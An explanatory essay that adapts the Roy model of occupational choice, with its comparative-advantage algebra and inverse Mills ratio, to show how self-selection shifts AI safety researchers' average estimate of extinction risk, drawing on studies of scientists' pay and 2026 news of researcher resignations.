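# The Roy model of occupational choice applied to AI risk researchers

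## What is the Roy model of occupational choice?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Journalists and survey organisations often ask these researchers for their risk estimate, meaning the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous is more likely to work on the danger than someone who finds the worry silly, so the average estimate within the field differs from the one a random sample would give.

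The gap between the average estimate in the field and that of the people who stayed out may be small, depending on how much people's beliefs about AI influenced their decision to enter. People also choose a job because they are good at it, because it pays, or because they care about what it protects. If everyone in the field had joined for the interesting mathematics, and a taste for mathematics were unrelated to views on AI, the two averages would match.

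The Roy model, a standard tool in economics, describes how people sort themselves between occupations and how that sorting changes the averages an observer finds in each one. The original model was about people choosing between hunting rabbits and catching fish. Economists have since used it to study migration, college attendance and the treatment of heart attacks. No published work seems to apply it to AI safety researchers, so anyone who wants that application has to build it, starting from the original model.

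### Hunters and fishermen

A. D. Roy, an economist at Cambridge, published "Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings" in 1951. According to Williams (2015), in *Self-selection*, Roy was arguing against contemporaries who treated the distribution of incomes as arbitrary, "developed by the process of historical accident". Roy asked what the distribution would look like if people chose their occupations on purpose. In the paper's economy, people can either hunt rabbits or catch fish. Everyone has some skill at both but can work in only one.

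Roy made the argument almost entirely in words. The economist Jan Tinbergen (1955), in *Letter to A.D. Roy*, credited the paper with showing why correlations between abilities matter, and asked for "a version of the mathematics behind your hunters and fishermen". Later economists wrote out that mathematics, and its core is very short. Taber (2015), in *The Roy Model*, describes a village where a hunter's wage is the price of a rabbit times the number of rabbits caught, a fisher's wage is the price of a fish times the number of fish caught, and each villager does whichever pays more.

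Suppose a rabbit and a fish sell for the same price. In a day, person A can catch 10 rabbits or 6 fish, and person B can catch 4 rabbits or 5 fish. A earns more by hunting and B earns more by fishing, so A hunts and B fishes, even though A is the better fisher.

A has an absolute advantage in both occupations because A catches more of either animal than B does. Comparative advantage depends on the ratio between each person's two catches. A gives up only 0.6 of a fish for each rabbit caught, while B gives up 1.25 fish, so A has the comparative advantage in hunting and B has it in fishing. Autor (2026) explains in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* that comparative advantage alone determines which occupation each person chooses, and absolute advantage then determines how much they earn in it.

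A person hunts when the ratio of rabbits to fish they can catch is higher than the price of a fish divided by the price of a rabbit. A's ratio is about 1.67 and B's is 0.8, so at equal prices A hunts and B fishes. If the price of fish doubled, the price ratio would rise to 2 and A would fish too, despite still being the best hunter in the village, because A's 6 fish would now be worth 12 rabbits.

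The gap between average earnings in two occupations is not what a person would gain by switching. At equal prices the hunter makes 10 and the fisher, B, makes 5, but B would make only 4 by hunting. An observer who sees only what people earn in the job they chose could wrongly conclude that B would double their income by switching. Hotz (2011), in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, presents this as the mistake that Roy's paper corrected.

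Sorting also makes the average skill within each sector differ from the village average. The average hunting skill is 7 rabbits across both villagers but 10 among hunters. The average fishing skill is 5.5 fish across both villagers but only 5 among those who fish, so the people who fish are worse at it than the village as a whole. Heckman (2021) points out at the start of *Generalized Roy Model* that sorting changes who is in each sector without changing the population's distribution of skill.

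Autor lists the three things that determine the outcome in Roy's account:

- how skill at each occupation varies across the population
- the technology that turns skill into earnings (a better net, say, makes the same fishing skill worth more)
- the correlation between the skills, that is, whether good hunters tend to be good fishers as well

### The version with normal distributions

Two villagers are enough to illustrate the idea, but a formula for a whole population needs an assumption about how skills vary, usually that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* (1987), Borjas used this assumption to study which people leave their home country for the United States. He treated the two countries as the two sectors and described the model as "formally identical" to Roy's. His version has since become the textbook one.

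The model uses two statistical terms. The standard deviation of a trait, written σ, measures how spread out the trait is. In a normal distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The correlation between two traits, written $r$, measures how closely they move together. Multiplying each person's distances from the average on the two traits, then averaging these products over everybody, gives the covariance. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when one trait rises in exact proportion to the other, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them.

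Call fishing sector 0 and hunting sector 1. The natural logarithms of what a person would earn in each are

$$w_0 = \mu_0 + \varepsilon_0, \qquad w_1 = \mu_1 + \varepsilon_1$$

where μ is the population's average log wage in that sector and ε is the person's own distance from it, which amounts to their skill. Logarithms are convenient because a wage is a price times a catch, and taking logs turns that product into a sum. The price then sits in μ and the skill in ε. The two skills have standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, and correlation $r$.

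A person hunts when $w_1$ is larger than $w_0$. Rearranged, that means

$$v = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0 > \mu_0 - \mu_1$$

The quantity $v$ is the person's comparative advantage in hunting over fishing, in log form. It is also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma_v = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 - 2r\sigma_0\sigma_1}$. Dividing the cut-off by $\sigma_v$ gives $z = (\mu_0 - \mu_1)/\sigma_v$, which is how many standard deviations above average a person's comparative advantage must be for them to hunt.

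The next quantity to find is the average edge among those who clear the cut-off. For a normal trait measured in standard deviations, the answer is

$$\lambda(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{1 - \Phi(z)}$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of people below it, so the denominator is just the share who get in. Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It depends on nothing except how selective the cut-off is:

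| Share who clear the cut-off | Cut-off (z) | Their average (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 |

The average rises slowly as the share shrinks. When the share of people who clear the cut-off falls a hundredfold, from one in ten to one in a thousand, λ less than doubles. The bell curve has thin tails, so most of the people beyond a high cut-off are only slightly beyond it.

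That gives the hunters' average edge. The question was about their average hunting skill, though, and a person can have a large edge in hunting just by being hopeless at fishing. So there is one more step. When two traits are jointly normal, someone who is one standard deviation above average on the first is, on average, $r$ standard deviations above average on the second, where $r$ is the correlation between them. Apply that rule to the edge and to hunting skill, and the average skill of hunters, relative to the population, comes out as

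$$E(\varepsilon_1 \mid \text{hunts}) = \sigma_1 \times \mathrm{corr}(\varepsilon_1, v) \times \lambda(z)$$

The gap between hunters' average hunting skill and the population's is the product of how much hunting skill varies, how closely it correlates with the edge that decides the choice, and how selective the choice is. If skill had no correlation with the edge, hunters would be average at hunting however few of them there were.

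If log skills are normal, letting people follow their comparative advantage makes earnings more equal than random assignment to occupations would, which answers the question Roy started from. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, proved this and showed that most of the model's main implications still hold under some departures from normality.

### When a sector attracts people below average in its own skill

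The correlation between hunting skill and the edge is a little opaque, since the edge itself contains hunting skill. Writing it out in terms of the two original skills gives, for hunters and fishers in turn,

$$E(\varepsilon_1 \mid \text{hunts}) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - r\sigma_0\sigma_1}{\sigma_v}\,\lambda(z), \qquad E(\varepsilon_0 \mid \text{fishes}) = \frac{\sigma_0^2 - r\sigma_0\sigma_1}{\sigma_v}\,\lambda(-z)$$

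If both occupations have workers, $\sigma_v$ and λ are positive, so only the numerators determine the sign. Hunters are above average at hunting when $r < \sigma_1/\sigma_0$, and fishers are above average at fishing when $r < \sigma_0/\sigma_1$.

Neither condition depends on prices or average wages. They move $z$, and so affect how many people choose each occupation and how large the selection effect is, but only the spread of the two skills and the correlation between them can turn an above-average group into a below-average one. Heckman (2023) writes in *Notes on Roy Models and Generalized Roy Model* that for a sector to be below average, the covariance between the skills has to be larger than the variance (the squared standard deviation) of that sector's own skill.

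As a made-up example, suppose hunting skill has a standard deviation of 0.5 in logs and fishing skill 0.25, and half the village chooses each occupation. If the correlation between the skills is 0.2, hunters catch about 42% more rabbits than a typical villager would, and fishers catch about 6% more fish. If the correlation is 0.8, hunters are still about 43% above typical, but fishers are about 9% below it. Good fishers are now mostly good hunters too, and skill makes more difference to earnings in hunting, so the more talented villagers tend to hunt and the less talented tend to fish.

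Taber gives two extreme cases, with the roles reversed so that fishing skill varies more. If everyone would catch the same number of rabbits, the best fishers fish, and they all earn more than any hunter. If rabbit and fish skills correlate perfectly but fishing skill still varies more, the best fishers, who are also the best hunters, fish.

Can both sectors end up with people who are below average at what they do? No, and Taber has a neat proof. Add the two numerators together:

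$$(\sigma_1^2 - r\sigma_0\sigma_1) + (\sigma_0^2 - r\sigma_0\sigma_1) = \sigma_v^2$$

The right-hand side is a variance, which is positive whenever people differ in their edge. Two negative numbers can't add up to a positive one, so at least one group must be above average. The group in the sector whose skill varies more is always above average, and both groups are if the two skills vary equally.

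Borjas's migrants obey the same rule, but the cases look different because Borjas looks only at the movers and compares their positions in the two countries. Movers can be above average in both countries if the countries reward similar skills and the destination has the wider spread of incomes. They can be below average in both if the skills are similar but the home country has the wider spread. They can also be below average at home and above average abroad, which Borjas calls refugee sorting, if the correlation between the skills the two countries reward is low or negative. For movers to be above average at home and below average abroad, the correlation would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Hotz explains that these movers would be giving up a place near the top of one income distribution to join the bottom of another, which someone maximising income wouldn't do.

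The model therefore does not presume that the best people move. Earlier work on migration had often assumed they did, but Borjas (1988), in *Immigration and Self-Selection*, stressed that no general law requires it. The evidence on whether migrants fit the model's predictions is mixed. Williams reviews a 2012 study by Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson of Norwegians who went to America when its borders were essentially open. Incomes were more unequal in Norway than in the United States at the time, so the model implies that migrants should have come from the lower part of the Norwegian distribution. Male migrants born in towns fit this prediction, as their families were 5.8 percentage points less likely to own assets than the families of men who stayed. The results for rural men were less clear. Williams also cites work on recent Mexican migrants that contradicts the model's prediction. The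 algebra holds given the model's assumptions. When its predictions fail, the likely reason is that it considers only income net of a fixed moving cost, while people also emigrate for other reasons.

### From wages to beliefs

Roy and Borjas studied average wages or the skills behind them. The only change needed to apply the model to AI safety researchers is to study the average of a belief instead, their estimate of AI risk.

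A belief of this kind is a probability, and probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, whereas a normal distribution has no ends. Roy's successors had a similar difficulty with catches, which can't be negative, and got round it by taking logarithms. For a probability $p$ the matching step is to take the log-odds:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20, 1% has −4.60, and 90% has 2.20. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so a bell curve can be used on it. It also spreads out low probabilities, where many disagreements about AI risk lie. Going from 1% to 10% is a slightly larger step in log-odds than going from 10% to 50%.

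Each step of the derivation then applies here, with the risk estimate replacing hunting skill and a person's overall inclination to enter AI safety work replacing the edge. Two of the results are different.

In Roy's village, people choose whether to hunt by comparing their hunting and fishing skills, so hunting skill is necessarily connected to the choice. An estimate of AI risk may not be connected to the choice to become a risk researcher. Selection shifts the average estimate among researchers only to the extent that estimates correlate with people's actual reasons for entering the field. That correlation could be strong, weak, zero or negative, and it has to be measured because the model doesn't determine it.

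The other difference is that there is now only one trait, a person's estimate of the risk. Hunters can be above average at hunting while fishers are above average at fishing, because those are separate skills. With a single belief, if the people who enter the field are above the population's average, the people who stay out must be below it, since the two groups together make up the population. When the field is small, the people who stay out are only slightly below average. If 1% of a population entered and their average risk estimate were one standard deviation above the population's, the average for the other 99% would be only about a hundredth of a standard deviation below it.

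## What leads someone to choose AI safety work over another job?

The hunters and fishers in Roy's model only had to compare two incomes. A programmer considering AI safety work usually has to compare a larger salary elsewhere with a chance of making a disaster slightly less likely, so they need to put the two on the same scale. The simplest way is to multiply the probability of the disaster by how much their work would reduce it and by how much they care about preventing it, then compare the result with the pay they would give up.

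As a formula, a person enters AI safety work when

$$p \times e \times a \times v > w$$

where the letters (some of which had other meanings in Roy's village) stand for:

- $p$, the person's risk estimate
- $e$, the effect of a year's typical safety work, meaning the fraction of the risk it removes, which is the same for everyone
- $a$, the person's comparative advantage in safety research, which is 1 for a typical person
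- $v$, the weight the person gives to the harm avoided, including harm to future generations, in the same units as pay
- $w$, outside pay, or how much more the best alternative job would pay in that year

Few people work this out explicitly. The formula only has to capture which way each consideration pulls and roughly how hard.

Suppose a year of typical safety work removes one hundred-millionth of the risk. Suppose also that a programmer estimates the risk at 10%, values her own life at $10 million and cares about nobody else. To her, the year's work is worth 0.1 × 0.00000001 × $10,000,000, or one cent.

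Now suppose she gives each of the world's 8 billion people a thousandth of the weight she gives herself. Then $v$ is about $80 trillion, and the same year of work is worth $80,000 to her. If the alternative job pays $50,000 more, she chooses safety work. At a risk estimate of 5%, the year would be worth only $40,000 to her and she would take the other job. Her cut-off is a risk estimate of 6.25%, at which the year is worth the $50,000 she gives up.

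So fear for one's own life is almost no reason to become a safety researcher. One person changes the odds very little, and everyone else shares the benefit. A high risk estimate makes a difference only to someone who also gives a lot of weight to other people. If the programmer also gave the same small weight to ten future people for every person now alive, $v$ would be eleven times as large and her cut-off would drop from 6.25% to about 0.6%.

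### The entry index

Products are awkward to work with, so it helps to take logarithms, as Roy's successors did with wages. The condition becomes

$$V = \ln p + \ln a + \ln v - \ln w > -\ln e$$

The left-hand side, $V$, is the entry index, and the right-hand side is a threshold that is the same for everyone because $e$ is. If the four logged traits are jointly normal, $V$ is normal too, so the formula that gave the hunters' average edge also gives the average entry index among safety researchers.

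Because the index is a sum, a high score on one trait can make up for a low score on another. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and gives the harm 20 times the usual weight is as likely to enter as someone who puts the risk at 40% and gives the harm the usual weight, since 0.02 × 20 and 0.40 × 1 are both 0.4. The table adds two more people with the same index. It lists all traits except the risk estimates as multiples of a typical person's.

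| Risk estimate (p) | Comparative advantage (a) | Weight on harm (v) | Outside pay (w) | Entry index (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 20 | 1 | −0.92 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.92 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.92 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.92 |

Wherever the threshold lies, either all four of these people enter AI safety work or none of them do. A journalist who met them at a safety organisation could not tell from their jobs which of them put the chance of extinction near 50%.

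In this version every trait has a weight of 1 (or −1 for pay), because the formula was a plain product. Real people may respond less than proportionally to differences in probability. If they treated a twentyfold difference like a 4.5-fold one, the weight on $\ln p$ would be about a half, and the person at 2% would need only 4.5 times the usual concern to match the person at 40%. The weights have to be estimated from data, and a lower weight on $\ln p$ means that belief has less effect on who enters.

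The index has two small technical limitations. It uses the logarithm of $p$, which is close to the log-odds for probabilities below about 10% but increasingly lower than the log-odds above that. Also, the logarithm of $w$ is defined only if the alternative job pays more than the safety job. A philosophy graduate whose other options pay less has a negative $w$ and would take the safety job even with a risk estimate of zero.

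### Talent and outside pay

Skill at machine learning makes a person more useful in safety research, but it also raises what other employers would pay them. In the Roy model, this skill therefore seems to count both for and against choosing safety work.

Let $s$ be a person's productivity in safety research and $o$ their productivity in the best alternative job, each relative to a typical person. What a year of their safety work achieves depends on $s$. Suppose the pay they give up grows in proportion to $o$, so that it equals $w \times o$, where $w$ is the gap for someone of typical ability. They enter when

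$$p \times e \times s \times v > w \times o$$

Dividing both sides by $o$ gives back the original condition, because $s/o$ is the comparative advantage $a$. Someone who is twice as good at both jobs would do twice as much good and give up twice as much pay, so they would make the same choice. General talent therefore doesn't affect the decision, just as absolute advantage didn't affect the choice between rabbits and fish.

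The model has separate terms for $a$ and $w$ because one can change without the other. A hedge fund trader and a university lecturer may be equally good mathematicians with equal promise as safety researchers, but the trader would give up far more money by switching. A funder who raises safety salaries lowers $w$ for everyone without changing $a$. The proportional rule can also fail. If technology companies pay their few best people far more than in proportion to their ability, then talent does discourage entry, by raising $w$.

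### Adding motives other than pay

In Roy's original model, people choose jobs only by pay. A person would therefore take a safety job only if it paid more than the alternative, and their estimate of AI risk would not affect the choice. Economists have since added other motives in two stages, and the choice equation for AI safety work depends on both stages.

*Marginal treatment effects* (2017), a textbook chapter, gives the standard definitions. In the basic Roy model, the only cost is the earnings a person gives up. The extended Roy model adds costs that an outside observer can see. The generalised Roy model also adds costs that only the person choosing knows about. A cost here can be anything that makes an option less attractive, and a reward is a negative cost.

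Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, writes the net benefit of choosing sector 1 over sector 0 as

$$I = Y_1 - Y_0 - C$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are earnings in the two sectors and $C$ is the cost. For AI safety work, $Y_1 - Y_0$ is $-w$, because the safety job pays less. $C$ is $-(p \times e \times a \times v)$, because the good a person expects to do is a reward. Setting $I > 0$ gives the choice equation again.

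This makes it a generalised Roy model. An economist with payroll records and CVs could estimate a researcher's outside pay, and perhaps their comparative advantage, but could not see how likely the researcher thinks extinction is or how much they care about it.

People also have to choose a job before they know how it will turn out. In Heckman's version of the model, they act on what they expect, given the information they have, and may regret the choice afterwards. For example, a person can join a safety team expecting to do useful work and then spend the year on something else.

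D'Haultfœuille and Maurel (2009), in *Inference on an Extended Roy Model*, estimated how much motives other than pay affected French school leavers' decisions about higher education in the 1990s. In their model a person continues studying if the expected gain in earnings exceeds a non-monetary term, which is negative for people who like the idea of studying. About 10% of those who went on to higher education did so even though they could expect to lose money. Without the non-monetary factors, attendance would have fallen from 83.1% to 72%, eight times the drop they estimated for a permanent 10% cut in the earnings of people with higher education.

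The study shows how poorly a model based only on pay can describe an ordinary career decision. However, French students differ greatly from AI researchers, and enjoying university is a different motive from wanting to prevent a disaster.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

Research on scientists' careers comes closer. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested whether jobs that let people do more science pay less. Comparing the salaries of different scientists could hide this trade-off, because the ablest may get offers with both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore studied biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and compared the offers made to the same person. The offers with more science came with lower pay, even when Stern excluded academic jobs. The result depended on comparing offers within each person, as one would expect if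 talent raises both pay and freedom.

Individual discounts can differ widely from an average like this. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about trading pay for the freedom to publish. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates put a higher price on publishing if they cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society, and a lower price if they cared about money.

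These differences also affect where people want to work. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), a survey of more than 400 PhD students, found that those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science (independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research) and cared more about salary than those who preferred academia. This is selection on a motive, and it would make the average academic's attitude to publishing a bad guide to the average PhD student's. The survey measured preferences before anyone had taken a job, so later colleagues can't have caused the difference.

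In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, candidates who considered themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, asked for more money to give up publishing. They also asked for higher pay when they could publish. Strong candidates can therefore care more than others about the non-monetary benefits of a job and still be hard for a low-paying employer to hire. Sauermann and Roach similarly found in *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, that more able people wanted a larger premium to give up publishing because they valued it more.

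Sauermann and Roach point out that some scientists may accept lower pay now in order to publish, because publications will get them better-paid jobs later. Similarly, a graduate might accept a modest stipend on an AI safety fellowship in the hope that it leads to a job at a large AI company. For that person the true $w$, counted over a career, may be small or even negative, so we can infer little about $p$ or $v$ from their low salary this year.

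*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about their employer's mission, such as doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge. In the model, a worker's effort depends on the bonus for success plus the satisfaction the worker would get from that success. If the worker has good options elsewhere, each extra unit of satisfaction lets the employer cut the bonus by one unit without losing the worker or reducing their effort. The pay cut a worker will accept therefore measures how much they value the mission.

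The model also includes more than one mission, and workers get less satisfaction from an organisation whose mission doesn't match their own. AI researchers who all fear extinction can still disagree about whether it helps to work inside a company that builds advanced models.

Someone who is worried about AI could keep a higher-paying job and give the difference in salary to a safety organisation instead of doing the work personally. If their comparative advantage in safety work is low, the donation might do more good. Besley and Ghatak argue that giving is an imperfect substitute for joining because donors can't fully control what an organisation does with the money, and because people like to be personally involved. These reasons matter more to some people than to others, so some people with high risk estimates and a lot of concern will still be donors rather than researchers.

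### People who fear AI and build it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). This work aimed to make AI more capable, since a model acquires most of its general ability during pretraining, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself.

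Several people at the large AI companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who previously worked at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability for extinction but called the pace of progress terrifying.

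People who run AI companies give similar estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, though Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction. Amodei's estimate overlaps with Hubinger's, even though Hubinger's job is to reduce the risk and Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models. But Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, said that such estimates are wild guesses and that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

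Under the choice equation, someone can worry about AI and still choose to build it. They may be much better at pretraining than at safety research, have a lot of money at stake, or give the harm only modest weight. They may also think that a careful company at the front of the race makes disaster less likely, and so count their ordinary work as a kind of safety work. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best, while Coxon judged that neither company was behaving responsibly. Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree more about what would reduce the risk than about $p$.

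Money did not determine when Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months and that staff must stay for six before their shares vest, meaning become theirs to keep. Leaving two months later would have cost him much less. Axios contrasts this with researchers who left other companies over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, so he sacrificed less than someone with no other savings would have.

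Coxon may not have held the same belief throughout his three years in pretraining. Axios reports that competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor together brought him to his breaking point, so his estimate may have risen during that time. The colleagues who agreed with him but stayed in their jobs are better evidence that belief alone doesn't determine what people do. However, they are a self-selected group, and Zeteo picked nine people because they were sounding the alarm. Their statements are evidence that some worried people build AI, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

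Drake Thomas, also on Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. If he meant one percentage point, $v$ is at least 100 times the value of his equity. But with the made-up effect used earlier and a risk estimate of 20%, a year of typical safety work lowers the probability of disaster by only two billionths, or about a five-millionth of a percentage point. For someone with $10 million in equity who would make the same trade, that year of work would be worth at least $2.

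The true figure could be far higher, since the promise only sets a minimum. But a person could make the promise sincerely and still turn down a small pay cut to work on safety.

Safety researchers can also leave for their own reasons. Alex Turner, whose job at Google DeepMind was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June 2026. In September he was still saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. A count of the people working in the field on a given day excludes people like him.

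### What the equation leaves out

Curiosity is probably the Roy model's largest omission here. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, describes the economist Paula Stephan's argument that many people choose scientific careers out of love for the subject, largely without knowing their prospects. Training takes years, and students often know little about the jobs that recent graduates got. A student might work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because neural networks are fascinating, and barely think about $p$ or $w$.

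Autonomy and novelty also attract people. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that high-ability graduates in startups earn roughly 20% less than their peers in established firms, and that they care about independence and the chance to work on cutting-edge technology. A small AI safety organisation can offer both, which could attract someone who has no strong view on extinction.

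Status can draw people toward safety research or away from it, because some circles admire the work while others think it sounds like science fiction. A student may follow the opinion of a supervisor whose reference they need. A researcher whose visa depends on a large employer may be unable to move to a small nonprofit. Employers also reject some people who want to do safety work.

One can put all of these into the index as a single extra term, $u$:

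$$V = \ln p + \ln a + \ln v - \ln w + u$$

If $u$ is unrelated to people's risk estimates, as is likely for visas, it weakens the connection between belief and entry. But friendships can raise both $u$ and $p$, because people whose friends work on AI safety hear from them about vacancies and also hear their arguments about extinction. They may then enter the field with a high risk estimate even if that estimate didn't influence their decision to join.

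## How far does the average risk estimate move when belief is one trait among several?

The more talent, concern and outside pay affect who enters AI safety work, the closer the entrants' average risk estimate stays to the population's. The gap is the product of three numbers: how widely risk estimates vary, how closely they correlate with the entry index, and how selective entry is.

To calculate how far the average risk estimate moves, we can replace $\ln p$ in the entry index with the log-odds of a person's risk estimate. We assume that all the traits are normally distributed and, for now, uncorrelated.

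### When belief alone decides who enters

Suppose everyone has the same talent, concern and outside pay, so that people differ only in their risk estimates. Those with the highest estimates enter and everyone else stays out. If the population's log-odds have average μ and standard deviation σ, and a share $s$ of people enter, the entrants' average is

$$\mu + \sigma\,\lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \frac{\phi(z)}{s}$$

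Here λ is the inverse Mills ratio from Roy's village, written as a function of the share who enter. If 10% enter, the cut-off $z$ is 1.28 standard deviations above average. The bell curve has a height of 0.1755 there, and dividing that by 0.10 gives λ of about 1.75. The average entrant is therefore 1.75 standard deviations more worried than the average person.

Animal breeders call λ the selection intensity and print tables of it. The values of λ below come from Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, part of a Dutch teaching resource on breeding. The middle column gives the cut-off, which is also the position of the least worried entrant when belief is the only trait.

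| Share who enter (s) | Least worried entrant (z) | Average entrant (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 3.96 |

A rough guess at $s$ is often good enough. Someone who believed that 1% of the population had entered when the true figure was 0.1% would underestimate λ by only about a fifth. But a tenfold error in σ would make the estimated shift wrong by a factor of ten, because the shift is proportional to σ.

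A very selective field can still have a small shift in its average risk estimate if the population it draws from mostly agrees. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on breeding, compares a population in which the top 5% reproduce with one in which the top 25% do. The selection intensities are 2.06 and 1.27 standard deviations, but the less selective population can have the larger shift if its members vary more. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the shifts would be 2.06 and 2.54.

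### When belief is one reason among several

When the other traits also vary, the entry index depends only partly on people's beliefs. The two steps used to find the hunters' average skill also apply to beliefs, and Autor writes them out in full.

Start with someone whose exact position on the index is known. Let $U$ be the number of standard deviations by which their index exceeds the population's average, and let $x$ be the log-odds of their risk estimate. For jointly normal traits, the expected value of $x$ lies on a straight line:

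$$E(x \mid U) = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,U$$

The slope is the covariance between $x$ and $U$ divided by the variance of $U$. Since $U$ has a variance of 1, the slope is ρσ, where ρ is the belief–entry correlation. If ρ is 0.5, people who are two standard deviations above the mean on the index have risk estimates that average one standard deviation above the mean. Their other traits account for the rest of their high index.

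An observer usually knows only that a person entered, which means that $U$ exceeded $z$. The average $U$ among such people is λ. Because the relationship is a straight line, the average of $x$ across all entrants is the height of the line at their average $U$:

$$E(x \mid \text{enters}) = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda(s)$$

Subtracting the population's average gives the central result:

$$\text{mean shift} = \sigma \times \rho \times \lambda(s)$$

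The spread of opinion, σ, measures how much people's risk estimates differ. If everyone gave the same estimate, the entrants would give it too, no matter how much it influenced their choice of job. The selection intensity, λ, depends only on how small a share of the population enters. The correlation, ρ, measures how strongly that selection acts on belief.

If ρ is 1, the formula is the same as the one for belief alone, and if ρ is 0, the average does not shift. If ρ is negative, entrants worry less on average than the population. That could happen if the people who would be good at the research, or who could afford the pay cut, tended to be sceptics. *Notes on Roy Models and Generalized Roy* (Heckman, 2022) calls the corresponding term for wages the selection bias term.

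### The same formula in plant and animal breeding

Breeders worked on this problem before Roy did. A breeder who picks the tallest animals as parents will usually get a heavier group too, because height and weight correlate. Walsh (2023) explains in *Selection on Multiple Traits* that selecting directly on one trait also moves the average of any trait correlated with it, within the same generation.

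*Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the response to selection as intensity times accuracy times usable variation. Intensity is λ. Accuracy, which corresponds to ρ, is the correlation between what the breeder selects on and the trait the breeder wants to change. Usable variation, which corresponds to σ, is the standard deviation of the genetic values for that second trait that parents pass on. The simplest version, the breeder's equation, has roots in Karl Pearson's 1903 writings. Jay Lush popularised it in 1937, fourteen years before Roy's paper.

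Dairy farming gives an example of an accuracy below 1. A bull produces no milk, so a breeder may choose bulls by their sisters' yields. A full sister's yield is half as accurate a guide to the bull's genetic value as a measurement on the bull itself would be, so selecting the same share of animals produces half the response. A job that sorts people by an index only loosely related to their beliefs also selects on belief indirectly.

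Breeders also need to know whether the next generation inherits the change, which depends on the genetic correlation between the traits. Inheritance doesn't matter here because the mean shift describes only the people who entered the field.

*Genetic gains under three methods of selection* (Finney, 1962) gives a general formula for choosing the top fraction of a population on any weighted sum of normally distributed traits. Finney warns that selection distorts the distribution, so the formula usually overestimates the gain from selecting again. Suppose an organisation hired only people already working in AI safety, and again favoured the worried ones. The formula describes how the field's members differ from the population, but applying it again within the field would probably overstate how much more worried the organisation's staff were.

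### Why four equal traits halve the shift

To find ρ, measure each of $k$ uncorrelated traits in standard deviations from its average, reversing the sign for outside pay, and add them up to get the index. The variances of uncorrelated traits add, so the index has a variance of $k$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$. Its covariance with belief is 1, because belief is the only part of the sum that correlates with belief. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

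$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 \times \sqrt{k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If the four traits in the entry index count equally, ρ is one half and the shift is half what it would be if entry depended on belief alone.

When belief is one of four equal traits, the shift falls to half, not a quarter, because a sum of four traits varies more than a single trait does. The sum has a standard deviation of 2, and the average entrant from the top 1% of people is 2.67 of those standard deviations above average. Their four traits therefore add up to about 5.33. Each trait contributes a quarter of that total, or 1.33, which is half the shift of 2.67 when belief is the only trait.

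If belief had shifted by only a quarter of 2.67, the other three traits would have shifted by the same amount, and the four shifts would add up to 2.67. On an index with a standard deviation of 2, that is only 1.33 standard deviations above average. The breeders' table gives this as the average for about the top 22%, not the top 1%.

Admitting the top 1% of candidates on four equally weighted traits shifts the average risk estimate about as far as admitting the top 22% on belief alone, so the field can be very hard to enter but only mildly selective about belief.

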